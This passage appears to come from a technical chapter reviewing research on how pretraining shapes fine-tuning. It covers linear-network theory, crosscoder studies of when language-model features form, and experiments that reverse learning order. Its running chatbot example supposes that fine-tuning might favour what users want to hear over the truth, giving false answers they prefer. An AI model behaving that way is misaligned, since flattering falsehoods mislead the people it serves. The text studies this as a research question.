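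Anguita and colleagues tested the theory on a ResNet-18, a standard image network. They pretrained it on 98 classes of the image dataset CIFAR-100, fine-tuned it to tell the remaining two apart, and repeated this with fifty random choices of classes. In line with the theory, starting the earlier layers with smaller weights improved accuracy after fine-tuning, although the individual settings did not always rank in a consistent order. Larger weights throughout the network lowered accuracy. Shrinking the output layer before fine-tuning helped with intermediate amounts of data. After fine-tuning, the network's activity used fewer dimensions than before, nearly all of them inherited from pretraining, as expected in the rich regime that depends on pretraining. A small transformer trained on modular arithmetic also generally did better with smaller initial embeddings (the vectors that represent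 its input tokens).

The regime also varies with architecture. Lippl and Lindsey improved a ResNet's accuracy by shrinking all its weights before fine-tuning. Vision transformers showed the same inherited, lower-dimensional activity without shrinking, and rescaling their weights in either direction reduced accuracy. We can't infer the regime of large language models from an image model trained on CIFAR-100, even though language models are transformers too. These tests also measure accuracy and the number of dimensions, and none checks which of two equally good features a network uses.

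### Features that are present, absent or reversed

Both analyses cancel the network's output before fine-tuning. Developers of language models usually keep it, because they start from a pretrained model for its ability to produce text. Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks*, keep the pretrained output and study what happens as the imbalance μ between the layers shrinks to zero.

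In that limit, the main part of the penalty does not depend on how strong a pretrained feature is. For a feature that pretraining did not use, it equals the size of the feature's weight. For a feature that pretraining did use, it is zero if the weight keeps its sign and twice the size of the weight if fine-tuning reverses it. Pretrained strengths affect only a smaller correction. When two pretrained features are exactly interchangeable, the main penalty is zero for every split that keeps their signs, so the correction determines the split and preserves the 100 to 1 ratio of the worked example. But if the data contain even modest evidence for the weaker feature, its low starting strength is a much smaller obstacle than not being used in pretraining at all would be.

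A network that already has the right features needs less data to learn a task. Suppose that 100 out of a million possible features are relevant. Ignoring constant factors, a network trained from scratch needs about 100 + 100 × ln(1,000,000), or roughly 1,500 examples. If pretraining has already supplied 95 of the relevant features with the correct signs, the network needs about 100 + 5 × ln(1,000,000), or 170.

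The main penalty also does nothing to remove spurious features that pretraining supplied. Training still drives their weights to zero if there is enough noiseless data to tell the features apart. With noisy data, Declèves and colleagues can guarantee only that fine-tuning adds no new spurious features before it has found all the relevant ones, so those from pretraining may remain.

Fine-tuning can also learn features that pretraining did not. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) studies a network that has learned all but one of the features a task requires. Its spare unit starts with tiny weights in a random direction. If the output layer learns much faster than the hidden layer, this small unit turns towards the missing feature while the large pretrained units barely change direction. The number of examples needed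 grows in proportion to the number of input dimensions, however many features pretraining supplied. The same amount of data is not enough when training starts from random weights.

The rule that unlearned features stay at zero applies to a different network, so this result doesn't contradict it. The ReLU network has a spare unit with small, nonzero weights, and its old features cannot fit the labels alone. The result shows that fine-tuning can build a new feature when the old ones are not enough. With ambiguous data, an old feature already fits the labels, and once the network uses that feature, no error remains to train the spare unit.

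### How much the data leave open

In *Features are fate*, Tahir, Ganguli and Rotskoff (2025) ask when pretraining helps. They pretrain a deep linear network on one task until it has learned the task perfectly, then fine-tune it on another. Each task is to compute a weighted sum of the inputs, and the angle θ between the two sets of weights measures how similar the tasks are.

If the number of examples *n* is smaller than the number of input dimensions *d*, the examples leave a share 1 − *n*/*d* of the directions unconstrained. A network trained from scratch has weights of zero in those directions, whereas a fine-tuned network keeps its pretrained weights. With both sets of weights scaled to length 1, the squared distance from the correct weights is 1 for zero and 2 − 2 cos θ for the pretrained weights. Fine-tuning therefore changes the expected error, relative to training from scratch, by

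(1 − *n*/*d*)(1 − 2 cos θ)

Pretraining helps only when cos θ exceeds ½, meaning the angle is below 60 degrees. When *n* is a quarter of *d*, pretraining lowers the error by 0.31 at an angle of 45 degrees and raises it by 0.49 at 80 degrees. Once *n* exceeds *d*, the examples constrain every direction, so the result no longer depends on the starting weights and fine-tuning ends with the same error as training from scratch.

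That last result depends on inputs that vary in every direction. The inputs in the two-feature example don't, because the two features always coincide, so no amount of such data constrains the difference between their weights. More data can therefore weaken the influence of pretraining only if the features differ in some examples.

Tahir and colleagues prove that standard measures of the distance between the pretraining and fine-tuning data need not predict how well features transfer. When a network with small initial weights learns a task, it keeps only the features that the task requires and discards other information in the data. In their linear network, the hidden features shrink to a single direction, the one that computes the pretraining task. If developers freeze those features and retrain only the output layer, the network cannot learn the part of the new task that lies outside that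 direction. Its error is then at least sin² θ, where θ is the angle between the directions of the two tasks.

The researchers found a similar pattern in ReLU networks with 1,000 hidden units. They removed some of the new task's features from the pretraining task and calculated how much of the new task the remaining features could not express. This quantity predicted fairly well how much data training from scratch needed to beat retraining the output layer. For the argument about values, this implies that how often a topic appears in pretraining text is an unreliable guide, and that researchers need to measure what the model represents.

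### Late components in full fine-tuning

Measuring a frozen network can also mislead about how well it will fine-tune. In *Towards Inadequately Pre-trained Models in Transfer Learning*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2022) took checkpoints of image networks at different stages of pretraining and adapted each one both by training a new classifier on its frozen features and by fine-tuning all its weights. Frozen networks usually did best at an intermediate checkpoint. With full fine-tuning, performance generally kept improving with longer pretraining, though the final checkpoint was not always the best.

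To explain the difference, they examined a ResNet-18 pretrained on CIFAR-10 photographs and adapted to handwritten digits. They used singular value decomposition to split the activity just before the classifier into main components, which have the largest singular values and account for 80 per cent of the total of all singular values, and residual components. They then trained a classifier on each part. The table gives each classifier's accuracy on the digits, in per cent.

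| Pretraining and adaptation | All components | Main only | Residual only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 epochs, frozen | 96.5 | 88.2 | 55.5 |
| 200 epochs, frozen | 88.5 | 58.7 | 71.3 |
| 5 epochs, fully fine-tuned | 99.3 | 99.3 | 27.8 |
| 200 epochs, fully fine-tuned | 99.5 | 99.1 | 54.7 |

Deng and colleagues conclude that networks learn the components with large singular values first, and that the residual components contribute more under full fine-tuning. If features learned late matter most after fine-tuning, that is some evidence against the claim that fine-tuning prefers established ones.

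The results support a narrower conclusion, that the residual components account for the later checkpoint's lead of 0.16 percentage points. The network does not depend on them, because the main components alone still give about 99 per cent accuracy after full fine-tuning. The evidence also comes from one pair of checkpoints on one easy task, and the decomposition cannot establish that a main component is the same feature before and after fine-tuning. A more serious problem is that the 5-epoch checkpoint had the more accessible features for recognising digits when frozen, yet did slightly worse once all the weights could change. Testing accessibility on a frozen model may therefore poorly predict what full fine-tuning does with it.

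Longer pretraining does not always help language models. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, to follow instructions. The checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3 per cent worse on a test of instruction-following than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. They did not see this drop in a 7-billion-weight model over the same range of pretraining. In their linear theory, each additional feature a model learns in pretraining is another that fine-tuning can push away from its pretrained value, so fine-tuning can damage late features as well as reuse them.

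### What this implies for the third claim

The third claim was that fine-tuning on ambiguous data favors the stronger or more extractable features. These models support the part about strength if the layers are roughly balanced, the output layer does not start too large and the data never separate the alternatives. The preference then ranges from overwhelming to slight, depending on settings that nobody has measured in a large language model. The models give less support to the part about extractability, because strength in them is the size of a feature's weights, which is closer to representation strength than to extractability.

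For the chatbot, whether a feature is present may matter more than how strong it is. But a model that has read trillions of tokens very probably represents both truth and approval in some form. If so, neither goal has the large advantage that an established feature has over a missing one, and the outcome depends on their relative strengths and on how far the examples separate them.

None of these models contains rewards, agents or goals. Each learns from a fixed set of labelled examples, and its "preference" is how it divides weight among inputs. Under reinforcement learning, a model's own answers determine what it trains on next, so a feature with a head start could also influence which examples the model sees.

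## Observation: the order in which language models acquire abilities

The theory takes the timing and strength of each feature as given, but researchers have to measure them in a real language model. Several developers have published checkpoints from their training runs, so the first of the four claims, that learning order is regular, is the easiest to check. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu and colleagues gave the same 91 tasks to models from four families and recorded when each model began to pass each one.

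### The order of 91 tasks

The models range from 410 million to 13 billion weights. They include three sizes each of OLMo-2 and Pythia, the newer OLMo-3, Amber, which was trained mostly on ordinary text, and Crystal, which was trained on a mixture with much more code. The main comparison adds another Pythia model, for a total of ten. The researchers used about 20 checkpoints of each model, all from within the first trillion tokens of training.

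Fifty-three of the tasks are simple, such as copying a string of random letters, turning "run" into "running", naming a country's capital or working out whom a pronoun refers to. The other 38 mostly chain simple tasks together. In one, the model has to turn "run" into "RUNNING", and in another, translate "hola" into English and write the result backwards. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the expected one exactly. A task's emergence time is the first checkpoint at which the model gets more than 80 per cent of the answers right.

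Liu and colleagues ranked the tasks by emergence time in each model and calculated the rank correlation between every pair of models. A rank correlation of 1 means two models learned the tasks in the same order, and 0 means their orders are unrelated. The mean over 45 pairs was 0.81. The lowest value, 0.64, was between the smallest Pythia model and the largest OLMo-2 model, and the highest was 0.93. The correlation between Amber and Crystal was 0.87, even though they were trained on different data. The correlations among the Pythia models are weaker evidence, because their developers trained every size on the same text in the same order.

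Language models learn copying and simple pronouns first, then changes between upper and lower case, then plurals and verb forms, then translation and other tasks that require knowledge, and finally multistep arithmetic and reasoning. In 54 of 76 cases, a composite task emerged no earlier than its components. In 19 it emerged before one of its components, and in three before both. All three involved naming the first letter of a phrase. A model evidently doesn't always solve a task by the steps the task's designers had in mind.

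### Fixed and relative thresholds

This regularity depends on how the researchers define emergence. They also tried relative thresholds, under which a task counts as emerged when the model reaches some fraction of its own best accuracy on it.

| A task emerges when accuracy first reaches | Pairs of models | Mean correlation | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 45 | 0.81 | 0.64 to 0.93 |
| 50% | 36 | 0.86 | 0.60 to 0.96 |
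| 80%, for three checkpoints in a row | 36 | 0.79 | 0.60 to 0.96 |
| Half of the model's best | 36 | 0.53 | 0.09 to 0.87 |
| Four fifths of the model's best | 36 | 0.50 | 0.08 to 0.77 |

Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to weak models. A small model might never get more than 20 per cent of three-step sums right. It would reach half of its best score at 10 per cent, perhaps very early and partly by luck, whereas a model that ends at 90 per cent has to reach 45. They argue that a fixed threshold is more meaningful because it marks when the model can do the task.

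That is a fair defence, but it also suggests that the models' rankings partly reflect difficulty, since a task on which accuracy stays low passes a fixed threshold late or never. Tasks that a model never passes all share last place in its ranking. Most of the composites that involve reversing a word stayed near zero throughout training, so two models' rankings can agree on these tasks even though neither model learned them. The high correlations are good evidence that the same tasks are hard for different language models, but the evidence that the models improve in the same order, once final performance is set aside, is much weaker.

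The order is also reflected in the models' internal activity. For each task, Liu and colleagues averaged a model's activity just before it began a correct answer. They then predicted the learning curve of a composite task by combining the curves of other tasks, giving more weight to those with similar average activity. The mean R² was between 0.68 and 0.84, depending on the model. This R² is a squared correlation, so it can be high when the predicted curve has the right shape but its accuracy values are too high or too low. When they used only simple tasks for the prediction, the shape often remained fairly accurate, but the average error in accuracy grew by 0.135 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method needs the other tasks' curves from the same training run, so it can fill in a curve that nobody measured but does not forecast the order in a new model.

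### One dictionary for many checkpoints

Tests of ability show when a model can do something, but not which features it uses or whether those features last. To follow individual features, researchers have turned to crosscoders. A crosscoder is a small network that learns a dictionary of features from the internal activity of several checkpoints at once. It approximates the activity on a given token as a sum:

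activity at checkpoint *t* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁(*t*) + *f*₂*d*₂(*t*) + … + a constant

Each *f* measures how active a feature is on that token and is the same for every checkpoint. Each *d*(*t*) is the direction that represents the feature at checkpoint *t*, and its length can change during training. A penalty on the product of *f* and the length of *d*(*t*) pushes the dictionary to use few features at a time. If a feature does not exist yet at some checkpoint, a long direction there would add to both the penalty and the error, so the length falls to almost zero. Researchers can therefore read a feature's history from the length of its direction. Separate dictionaries for each checkpoint would not allow this, because their features would not be matched to each other.

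In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) fitted crosscoders to 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models, from the random starting weights to the end of training at step 143,000. Most features had one of two histories. Some were present at the start, weakened and recovered around step 128, and then slowly decayed. Others began to form around step 1,000, about 2 billion tokens into a run of 300 billion. Before then, the model mainly learns how often single words and pairs of words occur, much as the theory of simplicity bias predicts.

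Features that form after this point tend to last. Most of them were present at more than 60 per cent of the 32 checkpoints. Because 11 of those checkpoints come before step 1,000, a feature that forms at that step can appear in at most 66 per cent, so most features survived almost to the end of training. Their directions kept rotating, though, and the directions before and after step 1,000 were nearly at right angles. The crosscoder treats a feature as the same one if it responds to the same text, even when the model represents it differently.

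More complex features tended to peak later, but only weakly. A language model rated 100 features for complexity, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with the time of the peak, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation. The difference in timing is clearer between particular types of feature. Features that respond to the previous token arose between steps 1,000 and 5,000, while features that help a model continue a repeated sequence, and features that depend on wider context, mostly arose between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

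### Early features that fade

A feature can persist in a model after the model stops using it. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) measures how much each feature contributes to subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "are" rather than "is" after a plural subject. It estimates how much the model's preference for the correct verb would change if the feature were set to zero, then divides the size of this effect at each checkpoint by its total across three checkpoints. The table gives some results for a Pythia model with a billion weights.

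| What the feature detects | Share at 1 billion tokens | Share at 4 billion | Share at 286 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The word ending "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| The word part "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

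The feature for "-ans" mattered early, but by the end its effect was less than a third of what it had been. Importance generally shifted from features for particular word endings to features for broader grammatical categories. The effect of the feature for "man", however, almost vanished and then returned. The measure ignores whether a feature helps or hurts, so we can't tell from these shares whether a feature kept its role or reversed it. Ge and colleagues found a similar turnover in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", where the most important feature changed as the model improved. A model's early success at a task can therefore last even though the features behind it change.

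*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) gives another example of replacement. When given a list of facts about several people and a question about one of them, early checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B organised their activity by the person named in the question. By 42 billion tokens of training, the model organised its activity according to the fact's position in the list. This change came before the model could answer reliably.

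The most striking decay is in the readout, the final weight matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary and turns the last layer's activity into a score for every possible next token. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) fitted a crosscoder to these weights instead of to activity. In the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, 24 per cent of the readout's features peaked early in training and then decayed. In smaller models that the researchers trained themselves, the median feature peaked at step 128, 64 or 32, depending on the readout's learning rate.

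But the 24 per cent figure depends on including checkpoints from the start of training. When the researchers fitted the dictionary only to checkpoints from step 256 onwards, less than 0.2 per cent of the way through the run, the share of early features that decayed fell to 0.02 per cent. Many of the features that decayed may be traces of the random starting weights, or of a brief stage in which the model predicts from word frequency alone, rather than concepts that it learned and lost. The pattern also varied between models. Nearly all the readout features of the largest Pythia model persisted, and most of those in OLMo-2-7B emerged late.

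In the claim about values, "early" can refer to very different times. A feature that forms in the first hundred steps may disappear long before fine-tuning, while one that forms soon after step 1,000 will probably still be there, even if the model relies on it less. Liu and colleagues could not have observed either event because their checkpoints are tens of billions of tokens apart.

None of this tests the second claim directly, because Ge et al. and He et al. both scale each feature's history to its own maximum. This shows when a feature grew or shrank, but not whether it ended up stronger than another.

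### Information before output

He and colleagues also measured how far a model's answers lag behind its internal activity, testing Pythia-6.9B on phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet". By training step 512, a linear classifier could use the model's activity to identify almost without error whether the subject was singular or plural. The model still chose between "is" and "are" at chance, because its readout did not yet use that information.

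*The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) reports that, on all eight of its tasks, classifiers could extract the correct answer at checkpoints where the model could not yet produce it. A classifier learns from labelled examples, so its success shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Fine-tuning also learns from examples, though, and might draw on information that the model's answers do not yet reveal. The time at which a feature becomes extractable may therefore be a better predictor of what fine-tuning will adopt than the time at which it affects behaviour.

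The delay depends partly on training settings. He et al. trained models of 31 million weights that differed only in how fast the readout learned. A faster readout closed the gap between activity and output sooner, but the models' final errors were almost the same. Two developers could therefore see abilities emerge at different times in models that end up equally good. This is mostly a problem early in training, because the outputs catch up on several tasks once the readout has settled.

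### When a model is easiest to adapt

If fine-tuning simply built on whatever a model had learned, more pretraining should always make a model easier to adapt. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, approached this by measuring how many dimensions a model's activity uses. If *p* is the share of the variation along each axis, the effective number of dimensions is

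exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*)

In the earlier example of two patterns, equal shares give 2 dimensions, shares of 80 and 20 per cent give 1.65, and shares of 97 and 3 per cent give 1.14.

The OLMo and Pythia models went through three phases. The number of dimensions in their activity first collapsed, while the learning rate was still rising. It then grew two- to threefold as the models learned to reproduce short phrases from their training text. Finally, it shrank again as the activity concentrated along a few main directions. Most of the improvement on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, came in this last phase.

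In a summary of this work on Google's research site, Lajoie, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) say that models adapt best to supervised fine-tuning well before their factual accuracy peaks, at about the time the first period of shrinking ends. The full paper's results are more mixed. Li and colleagues fine-tuned successive checkpoints of a small OLMo-2 model on a set of conversations. With longer pretraining, the fine-tuned model did steadily better on new conversations from the same set. Its error rose on a different set of instructions, although the figure's caption describes this result as levelling off. Which checkpoint adapts best therefore depends on whether the developer cares about cases like the fine-tuning data or unlike them, and for values the unlike cases matter more.

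The researchers also fine-tuned each checkpoint on the two datasets separately and had another model judge the answers. The version trained on the conversations won 14 per cent of comparisons at an earlier checkpoint and 9 per cent after more pretraining. They concluded that longer pretraining made the model more sensitive to the choice of fine-tuning data. This fits Springer and colleagues' finding that extended pretraining can make fine-tuning more damaging, but it is some evidence against the idea that features become harder to override the longer a model has had them.

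In another test, Li and colleagues removed the ten directions that account for the most variation in a model's activity, then gave the model science questions with four possible answers. Across six models, accuracy changed by at most about one percentage point. When they kept only those ten directions, accuracy fell to between 16 and 23 per cent, no better than guessing. The ten directions were evidently not the ones needed for these questions, so a feature's share of the variation may be a poor guide to how much a model relies on it. Li and colleagues describe their findings as "primarily correlational", and this test involved no fine-tuning.

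Fine-tuning can also supply an ability that an early checkpoint lacks. *Manifold Pretraining Engineering* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on 7,000 examples brought a checkpoint of OLMo-2-7B, taken 9 billion tokens into training, to 62 per cent accuracy on new cases after ten passes through the data and about 95 per cent after 30. Adding a training term that encouraged a suitable geometric arrangement of the model's internal activity brought it to 99.9 per cent after ten passes. Averaged over seven domains, this term helped most when the model was 50 to 75 per cent capable and hurt slightly above 90 per cent. Some structure in the activity may therefore be easiest to exploit while the corresponding ability is incomplete.

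### From abilities to goals

None of the abilities or features tracked in these studies is a candidate goal. The 91 tasks include naming capitals and extracting facts from a passage, but a model that can do both can still give a user a false answer the user would prefer. The crosscoder studies track features for plurals, prepositions and repeated sequences. Persona directions are closer to goals, and the chapter on character traits covers when they form.

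To extend the method to the chatbot's two candidate goals, a researcher would need one test of whether a model represents the truth of a statement and another of whether it represents what a listener wants to hear. Fixed thresholds partly rank tests by difficulty, so approval might "emerge" first merely because the researcher chose obvious examples of praise and difficult factual claims. Relative thresholds would reduce that problem, but different models agree least under them.

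The researchers sometimes intervened by removing features or speeding up the readout, but none of them made a model learn one feature before another and then checked which one fine-tuning adopted. One would therefore expect a correlation of 0.81 between models whether order is a cause of what fine-tuning adopts or only a by-product.

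## Experiments that change the learning order in small networks

Researchers can reverse the learning order in a small network and see whether the outcome changes. This is the most direct way to test the second claim, that features learned early end up stronger.

### What an untrained network already contains

Some features have an advantage before training begins. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) made images that each combined one of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, and passed them through image networks with random weights. They trained a linear classifier to identify each feature from the activity of the upper layers. Colour was the easiest to identify, followed by shape and then texture.

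Next, they trained networks on images in which two features always went together, so either one was enough to predict the label. The networks came to represent colour much more clearly than shape, and shape much more clearly than texture, which is the same ranking as in the untrained networks. The less clearly represented feature sometimes became harder to read from the network than it had been before training. This happened to shape in some layers of AlexNet, an older image network, even though shape predicted the label perfectly.

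Learning order cannot explain the ranking in an untrained network. That ranking comes from the architecture and the images, which could therefore cause both learning order and later use.

### One easy feature and one hard one

To isolate the effect of order, Lampinen and colleagues trained a network to compute two features, each with its own output, so that the features did not compete to predict the same label. Each input has 32 bits. The easy feature is the value of one bit, and the hard feature is the parity of four others. Knowing any three of those four bits gives no information about their parity, so the network has to combine all four. After training on 4,096 examples, it gets both features right on every input in a separate test set.

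The researchers used linear regression to measure each feature's representation strength, which is the share of the variation in the last hidden layer's activity (64 units) that the feature explains.

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy feature explains more than 50 per cent of the variation in the network's activity, and the hard one only about 5 per cent. For a feature with two equally common values, this share is proportional to the squared distance between the average activity for one value and the average for the other. A tenfold difference in share therefore means that the easy feature moves the average activity about 3.2 (√10) times as far.

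The network uses the directions that this method finds. Pushing the activity along one feature's direction could reverse the network's answers about that feature without affecting its answers about the other. Smaller pushes were enough to reverse its answers about the hard feature.

A linear classifier can read the easy feature from the untrained network with at least 98 per cent accuracy, and the network learns it almost immediately. But the feature's contribution to the network's activity keeps growing long afterwards, especially while the network is learning the hard feature fastest. Learning the hard feature therefore seems to strengthen the easy one, whereas in the two-layer linear model a pattern stops growing once the network has learned it.

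### Reversing the order

Lampinen and colleagues compared three training schedules: learning both features together, learning the easy one fully before adding the hard one, and the reverse. Starting with the easy feature changed little, because the network learns that feature first anyway. When the network started with the hard feature, that feature initially explained more of the variation, but the easy one overtook it soon after being added and still finished ahead, by a smaller margin than under the other schedules.

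Learning order therefore explains some of the gap, and the number of ways to compute the hard feature explains another part. In the simpler task of checking whether exactly one of two bits is on, a network can check that at least one is on and that they are not both on. It can also check for the first without the second, or the second without the first. These methods leave different intermediate results in the network's activity, and a regression on the final answer misses some of them. The easy feature has no such intermediate results.

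To include them, the researchers ran another regression that used all 16 possible patterns of the four relevant bits. Any function of those bits, including any intermediate step that depends only on them, is a weighted sum of these patterns.

| Training schedule | Regression on the parity alone | Regression on all 16 patterns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both features together | Easy feature far ahead | Easy feature still well ahead |
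| Hard feature first | Easy feature ahead by less | No gap, or a slight lead for the hard feature |

The gap disappears only with both changes, so learning order is one of several causes. The networks reach the same accuracy on the same task but represent the features differently depending on which they learned first. In the two-layer linear model, however, reversing the order did not change the final strengths.

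The regression on all 16 patterns probably overstates the hard feature's strength, because it counts any trace of the four bits, whether or not the network uses it to compute their parity. Even in the untrained network, these patterns explained more of the variation than the easy feature did. The schedule gives the first feature more training as well as earlier training, so the extra training could explain some of the narrowing.

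In another experiment, Lampinen and colleagues varied how often features occurred. Features present in 10 per cent of examples explained less of the variation in the network's activity than equally difficult features present in half of them, although the network computed all of them perfectly. They suggest that the common features receive more updates and so are learned earlier. But some of the difference follows from how variance is calculated. A yes-or-no feature that occurs with frequency *p* has variance *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.09 for the rare features and 0.25 for the common ones. If a rare and a common feature moved the activity equally far, the rare one would still explain only 36 per cent as much variation.

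### When the early feature ends up weaker

The feature a network learns first does not always explain the most variation in its representations. Lampinen and colleagues also trained image networks to report the colour, texture and shape of a single object, and every network learned colour first and shape last. In ordinary convolutional networks, colour explained the most variation in the final pooling layer, as expected. In residual networks, where connections carry information past some of the layers, colour explained the most variation only briefly, and by the end of training shape explained much more. This contradicts the second claim in a widely used architecture.

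The exception depends on details of the task. When the researchers added two irrelevant objects to each image and reduced the labels to two per feature, colour and texture explained more variation than shape even in the residual networks. The researchers suspect that residual connections favour features, such as shape, that combine information from a large area. Adding such connections to the networks that processed bits did not change which feature dominated.

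Dropout, which switches off random units during training, is another exception. Without dropout, the easy feature had a large lead under every optimizer tested. With moderate or high dropout, the lead disappeared or reversed under most optimizers, including Adam, but remained under ordinary gradient descent.

This could matter for language models, whose developers commonly use variants of Adam. But the reversal appeared only when training had fully converged. When accuracy on the hard feature was between 90 and 95 per cent, the easy feature was ahead under every optimizer. Small transformers trained on letter sequences also kept their usual biases under dropout, even at more than 99 per cent accuracy. Large models rarely train to full convergence on everything in their data, so Lampinen and colleagues expect them to resemble the earlier stage, in which easy features dominate.

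### Changing the order in other networks

The researchers also taught transformers eight features of letter sequences, one at a time. The order affected the final representations, but less than in the simpler networks. In the encoder, the part of the transformer that reads the input, the ranking of features hardly changed once the network had learned the first few. The researchers suggest that the encoder's activity may already have been good enough for the later features, leaving little need to reorganise it.

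In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained networks to sort eight items into two classes. A rule based on one feature worked for six items and failed for the other two. Some networks saw these exceptions more often as training went on, some saw them less often, and the rest saw a constant mixture. All the networks saw each item equally often overall, so the order of training varied but the amount did not.

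Compared with the constant mixture, starting with the rule raised accuracy on the exceptions by 7 percentage points, and starting with the exceptions lowered it by 13. These differences could reflect only what the networks had seen most recently, so the researchers repeated the training and added a final block with the usual mixture. Starting with the exceptions then no longer lowered accuracy, but starting with the rule still raised it by 4 points.

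The networks that started with the exceptions did not handle them best, so early material does not always have a lasting advantage. Exceptions make sense only in relation to a rule, whereas Lampinen and colleagues' two features are independent. Teaching a hard concept early may not help if it builds on an easier one that the network has not learned yet.

In a second experiment, Rubruck and colleagues first trained networks on either a rule about one feature or a rule that combined two features. The hidden activity had an effective dimension of about 1.1 after training on the one-feature rule, compared with 2.9 after the combined rule. When the networks then learned the task with exceptions, starting with that task's rule helped them by 5 points after one-feature training and by 2 points after combined-rule training. When the researchers froze the hidden layer throughout, the benefit no longer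 depended on the earlier training. This is good evidence that earlier training can affect later learning through the representation it leaves behind, although the effect was small.

The best evidence from larger networks concerns vision. Image networks usually rely on texture more than shape, so a network may classify a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) made texture harder to use early in training by starting with blurred images that had little contrast or colour. The images gradually became clearer, roughly as a child's vision does.

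When an image's shape and texture suggested different classes, a standard ResNet-50 trained on 1.5 million images chose the shape class in 34 per cent of the cases where it chose either one. With the gradual schedule, it did so in 70 to 90 per cent of such cases, depending on the settings. The 70 per cent version was slightly more accurate on ordinary images than the standard network. Eight other architectures, including vision transformers, also shifted towards shape.

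To test whether degraded images encourage the use of shape regardless of when a network sees them, Lu and colleagues shuffled the levels of blur, contrast and colour in time. The resulting network relied on shape markedly less than the one trained on the gradual schedule, so the order contributed to the effect. The most recent training images can't explain the difference, because the gradual schedule ended with clear images in which texture was fully available. The reliance on shape appeared about a fifteenth of the way through training and stayed fairly stable.

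In this experiment, shape and texture both predict the label, so a network that already classifies images well by shape has little error left from which to learn texture. The experiment measures which feature a network uses, not how strongly it represents each one, so the result is more relevant to ambiguous training data than to the second claim.

Observations of an ordinary ResNet-50 are also compatible with the second claim. Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, extracted 10,000 features from the network and found that simple features generally appeared earlier and had more influence on its decisions. *Representation biases* cites this result as evidence that the pattern extends to larger models. But the ResNet-50 study did not change the learning order, unlike the experiments that reversed it, so simplicity could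 explain both the earlier appearance and the greater influence.

### Which feature a new classifier uses

A strong representation matters to the argument about values only if later training relies on it. When features compete to predict a label, networks may rely more on an easy feature even if it predicts the label less accurately. Hermann and Lampinen trained a network on a hard feature that matched the label 90 per cent of the time and an easy one that matched it less often. The network relied more on the easy feature even when that feature matched the label only 80 per cent of the time.

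In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separate how reliable a feature is (its predictivity) from how easy it is to extract (its availability). They made a feature more available by increasing its size in the input, then measured how much more a network relied on it than the statistically best classifier would. Nonlinear networks relied too much on the more available feature, and deeper networks did so more.

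Their theory for very wide two-layer ReLU networks predicts that the network relies more on the feature with the larger product *a*μ, where *a* is the feature's availability and μ measures its predictivity. A feature that matches the label 90 per cent of the time has μ = 1.28, and one that matches it 85 per cent of the time has μ = 1.04. The network therefore relies more on the second feature once it is about 1.24 times as available as the first. The derivation uses several approximations and predicts only which feature the network relies on more, not by how much.

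The theory predicts no such bias in linear networks, whereas the earlier models of fine-tuning showed a strong one. These results are compatible because the theory assumes that the network's internal features barely change during training, while the strongest head starts came from networks whose features do change.

Hermann and colleagues also tested photographs of birds against different backgrounds. When they reduced the area of the background or removed its colour, networks classified birds on misleading backgrounds more accurately. This experiment directly changes availability but not the training schedule, so it shows that a common cause can influence which feature a network uses without any deliberate change in learning order.

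The amount of training data also affects which features a network learns. Marty and colleagues found that, as their compression theory predicts, networks given more examples moved from simple shortcuts to more complex features. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) reports a less consistent effect in small transformers. Each input contained five easy clues that were right 60 per cent of the time and one parity feature that was always right. With 8,000 examples, the transformers usually failed to use the parity feature when it was spread over ten or more bits. Drawing new examples at every step often made the transformers do worse, although it helped simpler networks.

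Lampinen and colleagues ran the test closest to fine-tuning. They trained new classifiers on the internal activity of networks that had already learned both the easy and the hard feature. The new label matched each feature with the same probability, independently of the other. They then tested the classifiers on inputs where only one feature predicted the label.

The classifiers relied on the two features about equally when both were weak predictors, but mostly on the easy one when both were strong predictors. The features were equally reliable in every case, so the best classifier would always have weighted them equally.

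This may be because strong predictors rarely disagree. If each feature matches the label with probability *p*, the two features predict different labels in 2*p*(1 − *p*) of examples. This is 48 per cent when *p* is 0.6 but only 9.5 per cent when *p* is 0.95. Fewer disagreements leave fewer examples that could correct a preference for the easy feature. The chatbot example is the extreme case, because truth and approval always agree in the scored answers.

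This supports the third claim, that later training on ambiguous data favours stronger features. But the researchers compared an easy feature with a hard one and did not vary the order in which networks learned them, so they did not show that teaching the hard feature first would make a new classifier more likely to use it. The classifiers also learned from fixed network activity, and Deng and colleagues' results suggest that features can contribute differently once fine-tuning changes the whole network.

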